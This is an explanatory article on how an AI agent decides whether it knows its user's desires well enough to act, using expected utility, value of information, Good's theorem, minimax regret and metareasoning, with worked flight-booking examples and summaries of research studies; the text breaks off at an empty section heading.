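# How an agent judges whether it knows its user well enough, and how that judgement guides its goals and its learning

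## What a user model is, and what it means to reason about it

A user model is what an agent believes about the desires of the person it acts for, including how strongly it holds each belief. An agent here is a program that acts on someone's behalf, and its beliefs are the probabilities and stored facts it works from. Every such program has some kind of user model, even if nobody designed one. For example, software that always buys the lowest fare behaves as if every traveller wanted the lowest fare. A user model can be wrong, incomplete or out of date, so before the agent books a flight, it has to judge whether it knows the traveller well enough to do so. This judgement, made for a particular decision, is called a *sufficiency judgement*.

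Suppose a user writes to her assistant, "Get me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday." In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) list flight booking among the things that language-model agents already do. They argue that user and agent need to reach common ground about the user's goals, so that either can correct a misconception before the agent does something irreversible. The request alone doesn't establish that common ground, because it leaves out most of what she wants. She also hopes to arrive before a dinner at eight, and she would accept one stop but hate two. Her desires include all of this, whether or not she states it. The request is evidence of those desires, and the agent's beliefs about them are what it infers from that evidence.

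In *Realism about user modelling*, Sparck Jones (1989) challenged a widespread assumption of the time, that the more a system models its user, the better. She argued that a user model's main purpose is to help the system make correct decisions. The model may also help the system reach its decisions efficiently or present them agreeably, but a system can do without those benefits.

Sparck Jones imagines a travel-agent program whose client wants to go to Istanbul and asks, "Can I go by train?" He may want to save money, think trains are fun, or dislike flying. If the program guesses "fun" and proposes the Orient Express when he wants to save money, the reply will seem senseless. If it asks for his reason, it may irritate a client who simply wants a train. Sparck Jones leans towards listing the trains with their times and prices and letting the client apply his own knowledge of himself. She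 argued from invented dialogues rather than trials with users, and considered only a single session. Language models can now interpret free natural language, which she thought was the obstacle furthest from being solved. But the client's question is still ambiguous, because it fits all three motives however well a program parses it.

### Notation

A few symbols make the rest easier to state.

- θ (theta) is one full account of what the user might want. The set of all the θ that the agent is able to consider is its *hypothesis space*.
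- b(θ) is the agent's belief in that account, a probability between 0 and 1. Over the whole hypothesis space the beliefs sum to 1.
- a is an action, such as buying a certain ticket.
- U(θ, a) is the utility of the action to the user, that is, how good it would be for her if θ were the truth.

The agent does not know θ, so it weighs each utility by its belief and adds up. The result is the *expected utility* of the action:

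EU(a) = Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

Take two tickets and two accounts of the user, with utilities invented for the purpose.

| | Price matters most to her | Time matters most to her |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight, one stop | 10 | 2 |
| Direct flight | 4 | 9 |

Before she has said anything about money, the agent gives each account a probability of 0.5. The cheap flight then has an expected utility of 6 and the direct flight 6.5, so the direct flight wins narrowly. Now the request arrives, with the word "cheap" in it. Bayes' rule tells the agent how far to move. It multiplies each old belief by the probability of the observation o under that account, and rescales so that the beliefs sum to 1 again:

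b′(θ) = P(o | θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′) · b(θ′)

Suppose travellers who care most about price would write "cheap" eight times in ten, and travellers who care most about time would write it twice in ten, out of habit. When the agent reads "cheap", its belief that price matters most to the user rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The cheap flight now scores 8.4 and the direct flight 5.0, so the agent switches to the cheap flight, with a one in five chance that this is the wrong choice.

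This is harder than an ordinary decision because the utilities belong to somebody else. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives an example of the ordinary case, in which a congressman can keep a safe seat in the House or run for the Senate. He values the House seat at 200, a Senate seat at 300 and a lost Senate race at 100. He is unsure how the voters will behave, but he knows his own utilities. An assistant that had to decide for him would be unsure of those too, and it would represent that additional uncertainty in its user model.

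### Accuracy, completeness and currency

A user model can fail in three respects, and each can fail while the others hold.

*Accuracy* is how well the agent's beliefs match the user's desires, and how well its confidence matches how often it is right (*calibration*). Suppose the Lisbon traveller wrote "cheap" from habit, but her employer is paying and she wants the shortest journey. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to price mattering most to her, and buys the ticket with the stop. Its model included both price and time, and nothing about her has changed, but its belief was wrong. We would need a series of cases to tell whether the agent was overconfident, because beliefs held at 0.8 should be wrong one time in five.

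*Completeness* is whether the model can represent every desire that bears on the decision. Suppose the agent has correct, up-to-date beliefs about the traveller's budget, her dinner and her dislike of second stops, but she uses a wheelchair and no θ in its hypothesis space includes mobility. It books a connection that leaves her 35 minutes to cross a large airport. Bayes' rule cannot fix this by itself, because it only moves probability among the accounts already in the space. A missing account in effect has a probability of zero, and updating leaves it at zero. The probabilities still sum to 1, so they don't show that an account is missing. Incompleteness is one form of *misspecification*, which also covers wrong assumptions about how desires affect behaviour, such as a wrong figure for how often hurried travellers write "cheap".

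Designers settle much of this in advance. Sparck Jones calls the user properties relevant to a system's task its "decision properties". She notes that the same property can matter to one system but not another, as a person's politics matter to a voting adviser but not to an arithmetic tutor. In her main example, a program that works out social security benefits, the applicant's disability is a decision property because the size of the benefit depends on it. A designer who leaves mobility off a flight assistant's list of properties has decided, perhaps without noticing, that it is not relevant to the task.

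*Currency* is whether beliefs that were once true of the user are still true. Suppose the agent learned two years ago, correctly, that the traveller likes to leave from the airport north of the city, ten minutes from her flat, and she has since moved to the southern suburbs. The model covers departure airports and the agent read its evidence properly at the time, but the belief is now out of date. An outdated belief is also inaccurate, but it differs from other inaccurate beliefs because it was once true. Sparck Jones distinguishes a user who stops wanting X from a system's discovery that she never wanted X, and adds that a system may find it hard in practice to tell which has happened. The distinction affects how the agent should repair its model. If it misread the evidence, it should distrust its way of reading evidence; if the traveller moved, it can keep reading evidence the same way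 but should recheck everything else that depends on where she lives.

### Object level and meta level

When the agent compares the two tickets by expected utility, it is reasoning at the *object level*, about the task and the user. It moves to the *meta level* when it asks whether it can rely on the 0.8 or whether its hypothesis space is missing something, because these questions are about the quality of its beliefs and of the reasoning that uses them.

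The psychologists who made these terms standard for human memory took them from logic and philosophy. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) describe a meta level that holds a model of the object level, with information passing between the two in both directions. *Monitoring* is the upward flow, which updates the meta level's model. *Control* is the downward flow, which starts, continues or stops activity at the object level. Control alone yields no information, so a system needs both to regulate itself. Koriat (2000) describes monitoring as the assessment of one's own knowledge, and control as the processes that use that assessment. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) extend the scheme from memory to reasoning and problem solving.

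For an agent with a user, monitoring means checking the state of its user model. Control means acting on what it finds, by changing the goal the agent pursues for the time being or by trying to learn something.

The standard case in Nelson and Narens is a student preparing for an exam. She first decides how well she needs to know each item, given the kind of test she expects and how much she expects to forget before it. They call this level her norm of study. She then studies an item, perhaps changing methods along the way, until she judges that she knows it well enough to meet the norm. A sufficiency judgement works the same way, with the upcoming decision in place of the exam.

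People run this loop badly. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students had to study each item, at their own pace, until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test. They recalled 49% of the items. The experiment allowed only one period of study per item, and people who return to the material several times may do better. Still, the fault lay in the monitoring, because the students followed the stopping rule but greatly overestimated how well they had learned the items. Nelson and Narens suspect that people often judge an item while it is still fresh in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to whether they will remember it next week. Their early results suggested that a short delay before the judgement improves it. They treat such self-assessments as an instrument whose distortions one has to measure, and the same approach suits an agent's reports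 of its own confidence.

In artificial intelligence, work on the meta level began from a different problem, the time that thinking takes. A chess program that examined every line of play would never move. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each further step of computation as an action with its own utility. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method that scored positions by the same formula, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, gave the classical treatment of the choice between acting now on the best plan so far and thinking more. According to Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, the meta level decides when there has been enough reasoning to act, and it has to treat the passing of time as a disadvantage.

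The question about users is nearly the same, with one large difference. A game program that is unsure of its move can choose better by computing longer. An assistant that is unsure whether its user cares more about price or time will still be at 0.8 however long it analyzes the word "cheap", because the missing fact is in her head. It has to ask her, watch what she does, or look something up. The *value of information* is how much that information would be worth to her, before subtracting the trouble of getting it.

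### A system that monitors itself

MIDCA, the "metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture", is a working program with both halves of the loop. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. Its lower cycle perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, checks its goals, commits to one, plans and acts. After each phase, an upper cycle inspects a trace of what the lower cycle did. The upper cycle uses expectations about thinking, each with three parts: the state of memory before a mental step, the step itself, and the state of memory afterwards. For instance, memory should contain a plan after the planning phase. When an expectation fails, the upper cycle looks for a cause and sets itself a goal. Cox and colleagues have implemented three types of goal: to switch to another method of reasoning, to change the lower cycle's goals, or to learn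 a specific piece of knowledge.

In the demonstration, an agent in a simulated garden must kill invasive plants with herbicide and keep the native ones alive. It does not know that the spray drifts onto neighbouring squares. When a native plant dies, the lower cycle detects the death but cannot explain it, which violates the expectation that memory will contain an explanation after a surprise. The upper cycle matches this failure to a stored pattern in which the agent sprayed and nobody else was near, and concludes that the agent's knowledge of spraying must be incomplete. It adopts the goal of learning what spraying does, extracts a rule from the failed attempts (a plant on the next square to the north dies too), and rewrites the agent's description of the action. In 2,000 random trials on gardens with three native plants to every invasive one, this agent achieved significantly more of its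 goals than a planner that neither learned nor reconsidered its goals. Its lead was smaller in a more evenly mixed garden.

The comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from monitoring and how much from learning alone. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a clean test against an agent that learns without metacognition, and they warn that reasoning about reasoning can waste effort under time pressure. MIDCA also models a spray can, not a person, but the same steps apply to the flight assistant. If the user cancels a booking that scored highly under every θ in the hypothesis space, the agent cannot explain the cancellation with any of them. It concludes that its knowledge of her is incomplete and makes it a goal to find out what is missing before it books again.

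Research on language models uses these terms more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, also divide metacognition into monitoring and control, but they find no agreed definition. Papers in the field often use the word for a model that only rereads and revises its answer. A flight assistant that revises its itinerary this way has checked its work on the task, but it may not have checked any of its beliefs about the traveller.

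### Sufficient for which decision

The agent in the earlier example gives a probability of 0.8 that price matters most to its user and 0.2 that time does. If it has to choose her seat, she would want a free one if price matters most, and would pay a little for a row near the door if time does. A wrong guess would lose her half a unit of utility, so the expected loss from assuming price matters most is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If the agent buys her the cheap ticket, which is non-refundable, and time matters most, she gets 2 units where she could have had 9, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 7, or 1.4. If a question annoys her by half a unit, the agent should choose the seat without asking but ask before buying the ticket, even though its beliefs about her are the same in both cases. If the ticket were refundable and a mistake meant only one unit of bother, the expected loss would be 0.2, and the agent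 could buy it without asking too.

Whether the other two faults matter also depends on the decision. An old home address does no harm when the agent chooses a seat, but it leads the agent to choose a flight from the wrong airport. A model that can't represent the user's mobility is good enough for choosing the currency she pays in, but not for choosing a connection. A general score for how well the agent knows its user would therefore be of little help, since the same knowledge can be enough to choose a seat but not a flight. Sparck Jones ended with the related point that a very limited user model may still be as adequate as the task requires. The student in Nelson and Narens likewise needs to know what the test will be before she can say whether she has studied enough.

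## Testing whether the model is good enough for the decision at hand

An agent's user model is good enough for a decision when nothing more the agent could learn about the user beforehand would be worth the trouble. In a simple form of this test, the agent weighs the expected loss from a wrong guess against the annoyance of a question, as it did for the seat and the ticket. This form assumes that one question will settle the matter and that the user will answer it correctly. The value of information can also be used when these assumptions fail.

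### What an answer is worth

Suppose the user now needs a flight home, and the agent has found two. The agent believes there is a 0.6 probability that price matters most to her on this trip, and a 0.4 probability that time does.

| | Price matters most (0.6) | Time matters most (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Fast flight | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

The value of acting now, written V(b), is the expected utility of the best action under the agent's present beliefs:

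V(b) = max over a of EU(a)

Here the agent would buy the cheap flight, so V(b) is 6.

If the agent asks a question q first and hears the answer y, Bayes' rule turns its beliefs b into new beliefs b_y, and it can choose the best action for those. It doesn't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it weighs the value of each by its probability. The value of information is the difference between this average and the value of acting now:

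V(b | q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(b_y)

VoI(q) = V(b | q) − V(b)

Suppose first that she is certain to answer the question correctly. There is a 60% chance she will say that price matters most, and the agent will buy the cheap flight, worth 10. There is a 40% chance she will say that time matters most, and it will buy the fast flight, worth 8. The average is 9.2, which is 3.2 more than the agent can expect without asking, so the question is worth 3.2.

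People's answers are less reliable than that. She may read the question in a hurry, or describe her usual trips and forget that this one is different. Suppose her answer is right 80% of the time, whether the truth is price or time. She will then answer "price" with probability 0.56, which raises the agent's belief in price to about 0.86 and makes the cheap flight worth 8.57. She will answer "time" with probability 0.44, which lowers the belief in price to about 0.27, and the agent switches to the fast flight, worth 6.91. The weighted average is 7.84, so the noisy question is worth 1.84, a little over half as much as the perfect one.

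Each question also burdens her by c(q), measured in the same units. The agent should ask the question with the highest VoI(q) − c(q), if that is above zero, and then repeat the test with its updated beliefs. If no question scores above zero, the agent should act. With a burden of 0.5 per question, the noisy question still has a net gain of 1.34, so the agent doesn't yet know her well enough to buy this ticket.

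A perfect answer is worth 3.2 units, which is also the expected loss from buying the cheap flight now (a 0.4 chance of losing 8 units). The two are always equal, because a perfect answer removes exactly the loss that comes from guessing wrong. So no question or series of questions about her desires can be worth more than the expected loss.

Now a third flight appears, a direct one at a sale price, worth 11 to her if price matters most and 9 if time does. The agent would buy it without asking, for an expected utility of 10.2, and would also buy it after either answer, so the question no longer has any value. The agent is still as unsure about her as before, with a probability of 0.6 for price and 0.4 for time, but its user model is now good enough for the decision, which it wasn't when there were only two flights.

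### Good's theorem and its conditions

None of these answers lowered what the user could expect. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, a free answer can never lower this expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and its history. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had given similar arguments before Good.

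The proof depends on one inequality. Let f(a, y) be the probability of the answer y multiplied by the expected utility of the action a once the agent has heard y. Then:

Σ over y of max over a of f(a, y) ≥ max over a of Σ over y of f(a, y)

On the left, the agent listens first and picks the best action for each answer, while on the right it commits to a single action for all answers. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that listens can still take the same action every time. Torsell notes that the gain from listening is strictly positive unless the same actions are best whatever the answer, as happened when the third flight appeared.

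*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions, which matter more to an assistant than the proof does. The information must be free, and the agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the facts that determine how well those actions turn out. The agent must be dynamically consistent, so that it later uses the answer as it now plans to, and its beliefs must form a proper probability distribution. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing that welfare can fall when other people respond to someone acquiring information. An airline that raised its fares whenever it noticed a hesitant customer would be an example. A question also wouldn't count as free if a fare ran out while the user typed her reply.

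Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, as when an agent isn't sure it heard the answer correctly. Other conditions are essential, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" if stated without the proof's presuppositions.

Good's theorem requires that the agent be free to ignore an answer, so it does not cover an assistant designed to treat every reply as an order. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and judges each action by its lowest expected value across the range. For such an agent, free information can have negative value if the agent must act on it, but not if the agent may ignore it. Having to act on information can also do harm when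 the agent has ordinary probabilities. Suppose the agent must buy whichever flight fits the user's reply, and her reply is no better than a coin toss. Her expected utility is then 5.8, compared with 6 if the agent had not asked.

The theorem also concerns expected utility as the agent calculates it. If the agent believes her answers are right 95% of the time but they are actually right half the time, it will expect to gain from asking and may end up with a worse ticket.

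The user may also not have made up her own mind. London and Mohseni prove a result like Good's for people who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that he wants the seeds and she wants the rind. Each had treated "divide the orange" as one option when it was really several options of different worth. They show that under quite general conditions a person gains, in expectation, by pausing to draw such distinctions before choosing. A traveller who thinks of "one stop" as a single option might realize, when her assistant asks about it, that three hours in the city where her sister lives is very different from three hours anywhere else. In a case like this, she partly works out what she wants by answering the question.

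### Confidence, entropy and regret

Many systems use a simpler test and act once they are confident enough. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent would keep asking questions until it gave some account of the user at least that probability. If its most probable account were at 0.6, it would rightly question her about the two flights, but it would also question her needlessly about the three.

A fixed threshold also ignores how bad a mistake would be. If the agent is 85% sure that price matters most, the threshold lets it buy the cheap flight, even though the expected loss from buying is 0.15 × 8, or 1.2, and the loss from asking her a question she would answer reliably is only 0.5. With a refundable ticket, the agent should go ahead even at 60%, but the threshold would make it ask. For the non-refundable ticket, the right threshold is about 0.94, assuming a reliable answer. The agent could calculate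 a threshold like this for every decision, but it would need the same estimates of the losses from mistakes and from asking that it needs to calculate the value of information.

*Entropy*, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ), measures in bits how spread out a set of beliefs is. Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, and certainty has an entropy of zero. When there are only two accounts of the user, an entropy threshold is equivalent to a confidence threshold. With more accounts the two tests differ, and entropy can mislead an agent about what to ask. Suppose the agent has no idea which of eight meals she would like on board, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, about three times its uncertainty about price and time. An agent that tried to reduce entropy as fast as possible would ask about the meal first, even if neither flight serves one and the answer is therefore useless.

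Both tests need probabilities, but the agent may have no good basis for assigning them when the user is new. *Minimax regret* doesn't need them. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have. For each action, the agent finds the largest regret possible under any account of the user, then picks the action for which this worst case is smallest. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, and his colleagues used this criterion to develop methods of questioning users about their preferences.

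| | Regret if price matters most | Regret if time matters most | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Fast flight | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The agent picks the fast flight under minimax regret and the cheap one under expected utility. If we weight the regrets by the agent's beliefs, the cheap flight has an expected regret of 3.2 and the fast one 3.6, so the cheap flight is the better choice, as it is under expected utility. The two methods disagree here only because minimax regret doesn't use the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

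An agent that uses minimax regret to test whether its model is good enough keeps asking questions until the smallest worst-case regret is below a tolerable level. When the third flight appears, its worst-case regret is zero, so the agent stops asking, as it would under the value of information. The drawback is that evidence has no effect until it completely rules out an account of what the user wants. If the agent were 95% sure that price mattered most, it would still select the fast flight, with an expected utility of 4.2 against 9.5. Minimax regret suits an agent that knows which desires are possible but not how common they are, or a decision for which the user wants a guarantee, though the guarantee covers only the desires in the agent's hypothesis space.

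### The test in practice

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the value of information to a decision about prenatal testing. The available tests could detect Down's syndrome but raised the risk of a miscarriage, and the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about each outcome. Doctors commonly recommended testing to all women over 35, in effect assuming that they all had the same desires. The alternative was to measure each woman's utilities for more than a hundred outcomes, which would have taken an impractically long interview.

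Chajewska and colleagues began instead with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women. Their program finds the best strategy under its current beliefs and calculates the expected loss from recommending it. If the loss is below a preset threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its beliefs, and repeats the calculation. Each question is a *standard gamble*, in which the woman chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds.

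They tested the method on 51 utility functions from an earlier study of pregnant women, estimating the distribution from four fifths of them and trying it on the rest. The results varied with the mother's assumed age. On average, the program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds, and its recommendations fell short of the best by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. Some cases were much worse than average, with a loss of up to 0.28 under the looser threshold. The program usually overestimated its remaining loss, so it tended to err on the side of asking another question. The test used stored utility functions instead of live interviews, so it didn't measure how often a tired or confused woman would have answered wrongly.

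Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the same rule into agents that run on language models. These agents have no database of utility functions, so they get the probabilities by prompting the model. At each turn the agent goes through these steps:

1. It has the model propose a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
2. It has the model put a probability on each account of what the user wants, and calculates V(b).
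3. For each question, it has the model predict how a user would reply under each account, which gives the probability of each reply.
4. It adds each imagined reply to the conversation, has the model state its probabilities afresh, and calculates the value of the best action.
5. It subtracts the cost of the question. If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the best one and returns to the first step, up to a maximum number of turns. If none has, it acts.

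Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals a player had in mind, for 1 point, and diagnose which of 15 diseases a patient had, for 10 points. It also had to predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, after seeing five of the traveller's earlier choices, and shop online from a request with missing details. The researchers compared the method with agents that never asked questions, agents that always asked a set number, agents prompted to ask when unsure, and agents with a confidence threshold.

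On the flight task, GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 0.17 when it asked no questions and 0.36 when it always asked four. The value-of-information method also earned 0.36, but with about 1.5 questions on average, when the penalty was 0.01 per question. The agent didn't question the traveller when her answer was unlikely to change its choice.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their printed results look slightly less favourable, with an alternative scoring higher in five places. The gap is small in three of these. The other two are in the guessing tasks at the highest question costs, where the method kept asking questions when it should have stopped. At a cost of 0.20 per question, an agent that never asked scored 0 and the method scored −0.96.

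The abstract gives the largest gain as 1.36 points, but the text describes a bigger gap in the guessing tasks, 14.14 against 11.49, from a different comparison. The 1.36 is the method's lead with Gemini over the best alternative of any kind, 5.01 against 3.65, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. The 2.65-point gap is its lead over only the agents with a confidence threshold, using GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01. There, an agent that asked every question it was allowed scored 14.40, slightly more than the new method. The threshold agents were also still improving at 0.9, the strictest threshold in the results, so a stricter one might have closed part of the gap. The scores are consistent with adding up ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would make the maximum 20.

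Two dialogues with the same cost per question but different stakes illustrate the method. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions with 55% confidence and guessed correctly. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have continued to the seventeenth question and made the same guess. In the medical case, an agent with that threshold would have stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The actual agent continued because the value of another question was still 0.70, fourteen times its cost, and by the thirteenth question it had changed its diagnosis to constipation.

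Dong and colleagues describe the method as free of parameters, meaning nobody has to tune a threshold for each task. But somebody still has to supply the utilities and the penalty for asking a question, in the same units, and in these experiments the researchers set both. An assistant that books real flights would have to estimate how much a question annoys this particular user, and the test would be only as good as that estimate. The test also relies on the model's own probabilities, which were reasonably close to how often it was right for animals but less close for diseases.

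### When no single question is worth asking

The rule as stated values each question as if it were the last one the agent could ask, which can make the agent stop asking too early. Suppose the airline offers a special fare with a five o'clock departure and a free day in Madrid. The fare is worth +4 to the user if she both wants to see Madrid and likes an early start, and −5 otherwise. The agent gives each preference a 50% probability and treats the two as independent. It can also book her usual flight, which is worth 0.

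The special fare has an expected utility of −2.75, so the agent would book the usual flight. If it asks about Madrid, the fare's expected utility becomes −0.5 if she says yes and −5 if she says no. The agent would still book the usual flight either way, so the question is worth 0, as is the question about early starts. But if the agent asked both, then one time in four it would learn that she has both wishes and could gain her 4 units, so the pair of questions is worth 1.

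Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, dealt with this by planning the whole conversation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model for acting step by step when the true state of things is hidden. In Boutilier's version the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the system either asks a question, which costs something and changes its beliefs, or makes a decision, which ends the process. Answers may be wrong with a known probability. If W(b) is the value of having beliefs b with the option of asking more, and we leave out the discount that Boutilier applies to later steps, then:

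W(b) = max { V(b), max over q of [ Σ P(y | q) · W(b_y) − c(q) ] }

Unlike the one-step rule, this rule has W on both sides, because an answer can be valuable for the questions it makes worth asking. Suppose asking a question subtracts 0.5 from the total value. After a yes about Madrid, asking about early starts has an even chance of gaining 4, so it is worth 2, or 1.5 after the subtraction. Asking about Madrid has an even chance of leading to that second question, so it is worth 0.75, or 0.25 after its own subtraction. The agent should therefore ask about Madrid, and ask about early starts only if she says yes.

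Boutilier gives a larger example, restated here in terms of travel. Six resorts lie around the shore of an island. The user would love two neighbouring ones (about 0.95 each on a scale from 0 to 1) and dislike the rest (about 0.05), but the system doesn't know which two she would love. Each of six tickets takes her to one of two neighbouring resorts, with even odds. A seventh takes her to a place on the mainland that she likes fairly well (about 0.75). Even if the system learns that she loves one particular resort, the best island ticket is worth only about 0.73, which is less than the mainland ticket. No single question has any value, so the one-step rule sends her to the mainland. A few well-chosen questions would identify the right pair, and the ticket for that pair is worth about 0.95.

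Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule uses the expected loss, which is about 0.2 here, so their program would correctly keep asking questions. But it chooses questions by their one-step value, which would be zero for every question, so it would have no basis for choosing one over another.

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation. For a small problem with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's program needed more than three hours of preparation on a computer of the time, although it could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The program also used rough approximations of W, which often made it loop or ask nonsensical questions. Boutilier considered the results preliminary.

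A compromise that needs less computation is to value several questions as a batch. The number of possible combinations of answers doubles with every yes-or-no question. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) avoids going through them all by using the central-limit theorem, the result that the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. This works best when the pieces of evidence are independent once we know the truth. Valuing questions as a batch still undervalues a conversation, because the agent can stop halfway. If the assistant had to ask both questions about the special fare regardless of her answer to the first, they would cost 1 and bring no net gain.

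### The test has a cost too

Dong and colleagues' agent must consult its language model many times to decide whether to ask one question. With five questions and two possible replies to each, it must evaluate ten imagined conversations at every turn. The user ends up waiting longer and paying more. Should the agent first work out whether the calculation is worth doing?

Russell and Wefald's game program weighed its own computation in this way. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the same approach to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care begins to have trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator at once. If they aren't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A program can calculate the probability of failure from her symptoms, but the calculation is slow and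 she may have a cardiac arrest while it runs.

Horvitz and colleagues define the *expected value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from computing for a given additional time, minus the loss caused by the delay. When this value is not positive, the program should stop and recommend an action. The program can't predict what it will conclude, but it can roughly predict how fast its estimates will improve. In their tests, it began with wide limits on the probability and halved the distance between them about every 36 seconds. It only had to determine whether the probability was above or below the level at which treatment becomes the better choice, and it could do this well before it finished the calculation.

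Working out the expected value of computation itself takes computation, and Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that this overhead can be significant. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue that the problem is one of principle. Suppose finding the plan π with the greatest utility U(π) takes too much computation, so an agent looks instead for the plan with the greatest U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. Maximizing U′ is the same kind of problem and usually a harder one, and it has its own costs, which U′ leaves out. Including them gives U″, which leaves out the costs of maximizing U″, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for its own costs of deliberation. They prefer to model an agent that doesn't know when it will run out of resources and has to act on the best plan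 it has found by then.

The objection rules out only a perfect solution, and Ortega and colleagues say explicitly that agents may still reason about their reasoning. An agent can stop the regress by following a top-level rule without deliberating about it, as long as the rule saves more effort than it takes. Horvitz and colleagues suggest working out such rules in advance, when no patient is waiting, and Boutilier's program likewise did its slow computation before interacting with the user.

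An agent can also learn the rule from practice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the fact that, if more thought never makes decisions worse, the value of thinking further lies between the value of one more step and the value of perfect information, which are both fairly easy to calculate. The method estimates the true value as a weighted mixture of such quantities, minus an estimated penalty for the thinking still to come, and finds the weights by trial and error on many problems. In a task where an agent had to divide its thinking among several options, the learned rule achieved 99.1% of the best possible performance and did significantly better than the one-step rule. It was also worthwhile, even after counting its own overhead, in a simulated emergency where a manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. For the special fare to Madrid, the value of one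 more step is 0 and the value of perfect information is 1. Any mixture that gives some weight to the value of perfect information makes the first question look valuable, though whether the agent asks it still depends on the weights and the penalty.

The ceiling on the value of information gives a flight assistant a rule that takes even less computation. The assistant can calculate its expected loss directly from its beliefs and the utilities, without imagining any replies. If that loss is smaller than the burden of asking a single question, no conversation about the user's desires can be worthwhile, and the assistant can act at once, as it could when choosing a seat. It would need the full test only for decisions like the non-refundable ticket.

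## Checking accuracy: does the agent's confidence match its record?

Every test based on expected utility relies on probabilities, such as the 0.6 probability that price matters most to the user, and misleads the agent if they are wrong. The agent infers these probabilities from what she asks for and chooses. It can check them by predicting what she will do next and recording how often it is right.

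### From choices to beliefs

A traveller who cares most about price may still take the faster flight now and then, because she misread a fare or was in a hurry. The usual way to allow for this is the *Boltzmann model*, which takes its name from a distribution in physics. It treats people as *noisily rational*, meaning that they are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, but have some chance of choosing any of them. If θ is the truth about the user, the probability that she chooses the option c is:

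P(c | θ) ∝ exp(β · R(θ, c))

R(θ, c) is the option's reward, which is what this literature calls its utility to her. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides the right-hand side by its total over all the options to get probabilities. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. Between two options, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the difference in reward). With β = 0.25, a difference of 4 units gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

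Take the two flights home again. The cheap flight is worth 10 to the user if price matters most to her and 0 if time does, while the fast flight is worth 4 and 8. The agent gives price a probability of 0.6. This time she looks at both flights and picks the fast one herself. With β = 0.25, the agent updates its beliefs as follows:

1. If price matters most, the cheap flight is better by 6 units, with odds of exp(1.5), or 4.5 to 1. She would pick the fast flight with probability 0.182.
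2. If time matters most, the fast flight is better by 8 units, with odds of exp(2), or 7.4 to 1. She would pick it with probability 0.881.
3. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that time matters most becomes (0.4 × 0.881) / (0.4 × 0.881 + 0.6 × 0.182), which is 0.76.

So one choice raises that belief from 0.4 to 0.76. But the result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the same choice would have raised the belief above 0.99, and with β = 0.05, only to 0.48. An agent that overestimates how reliably people choose will therefore become too confident, even if its arithmetic is correct. It can estimate β from a series of her choices, though a low estimate may also mean that she has desires the agent's model leaves out.

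### Keeping a record

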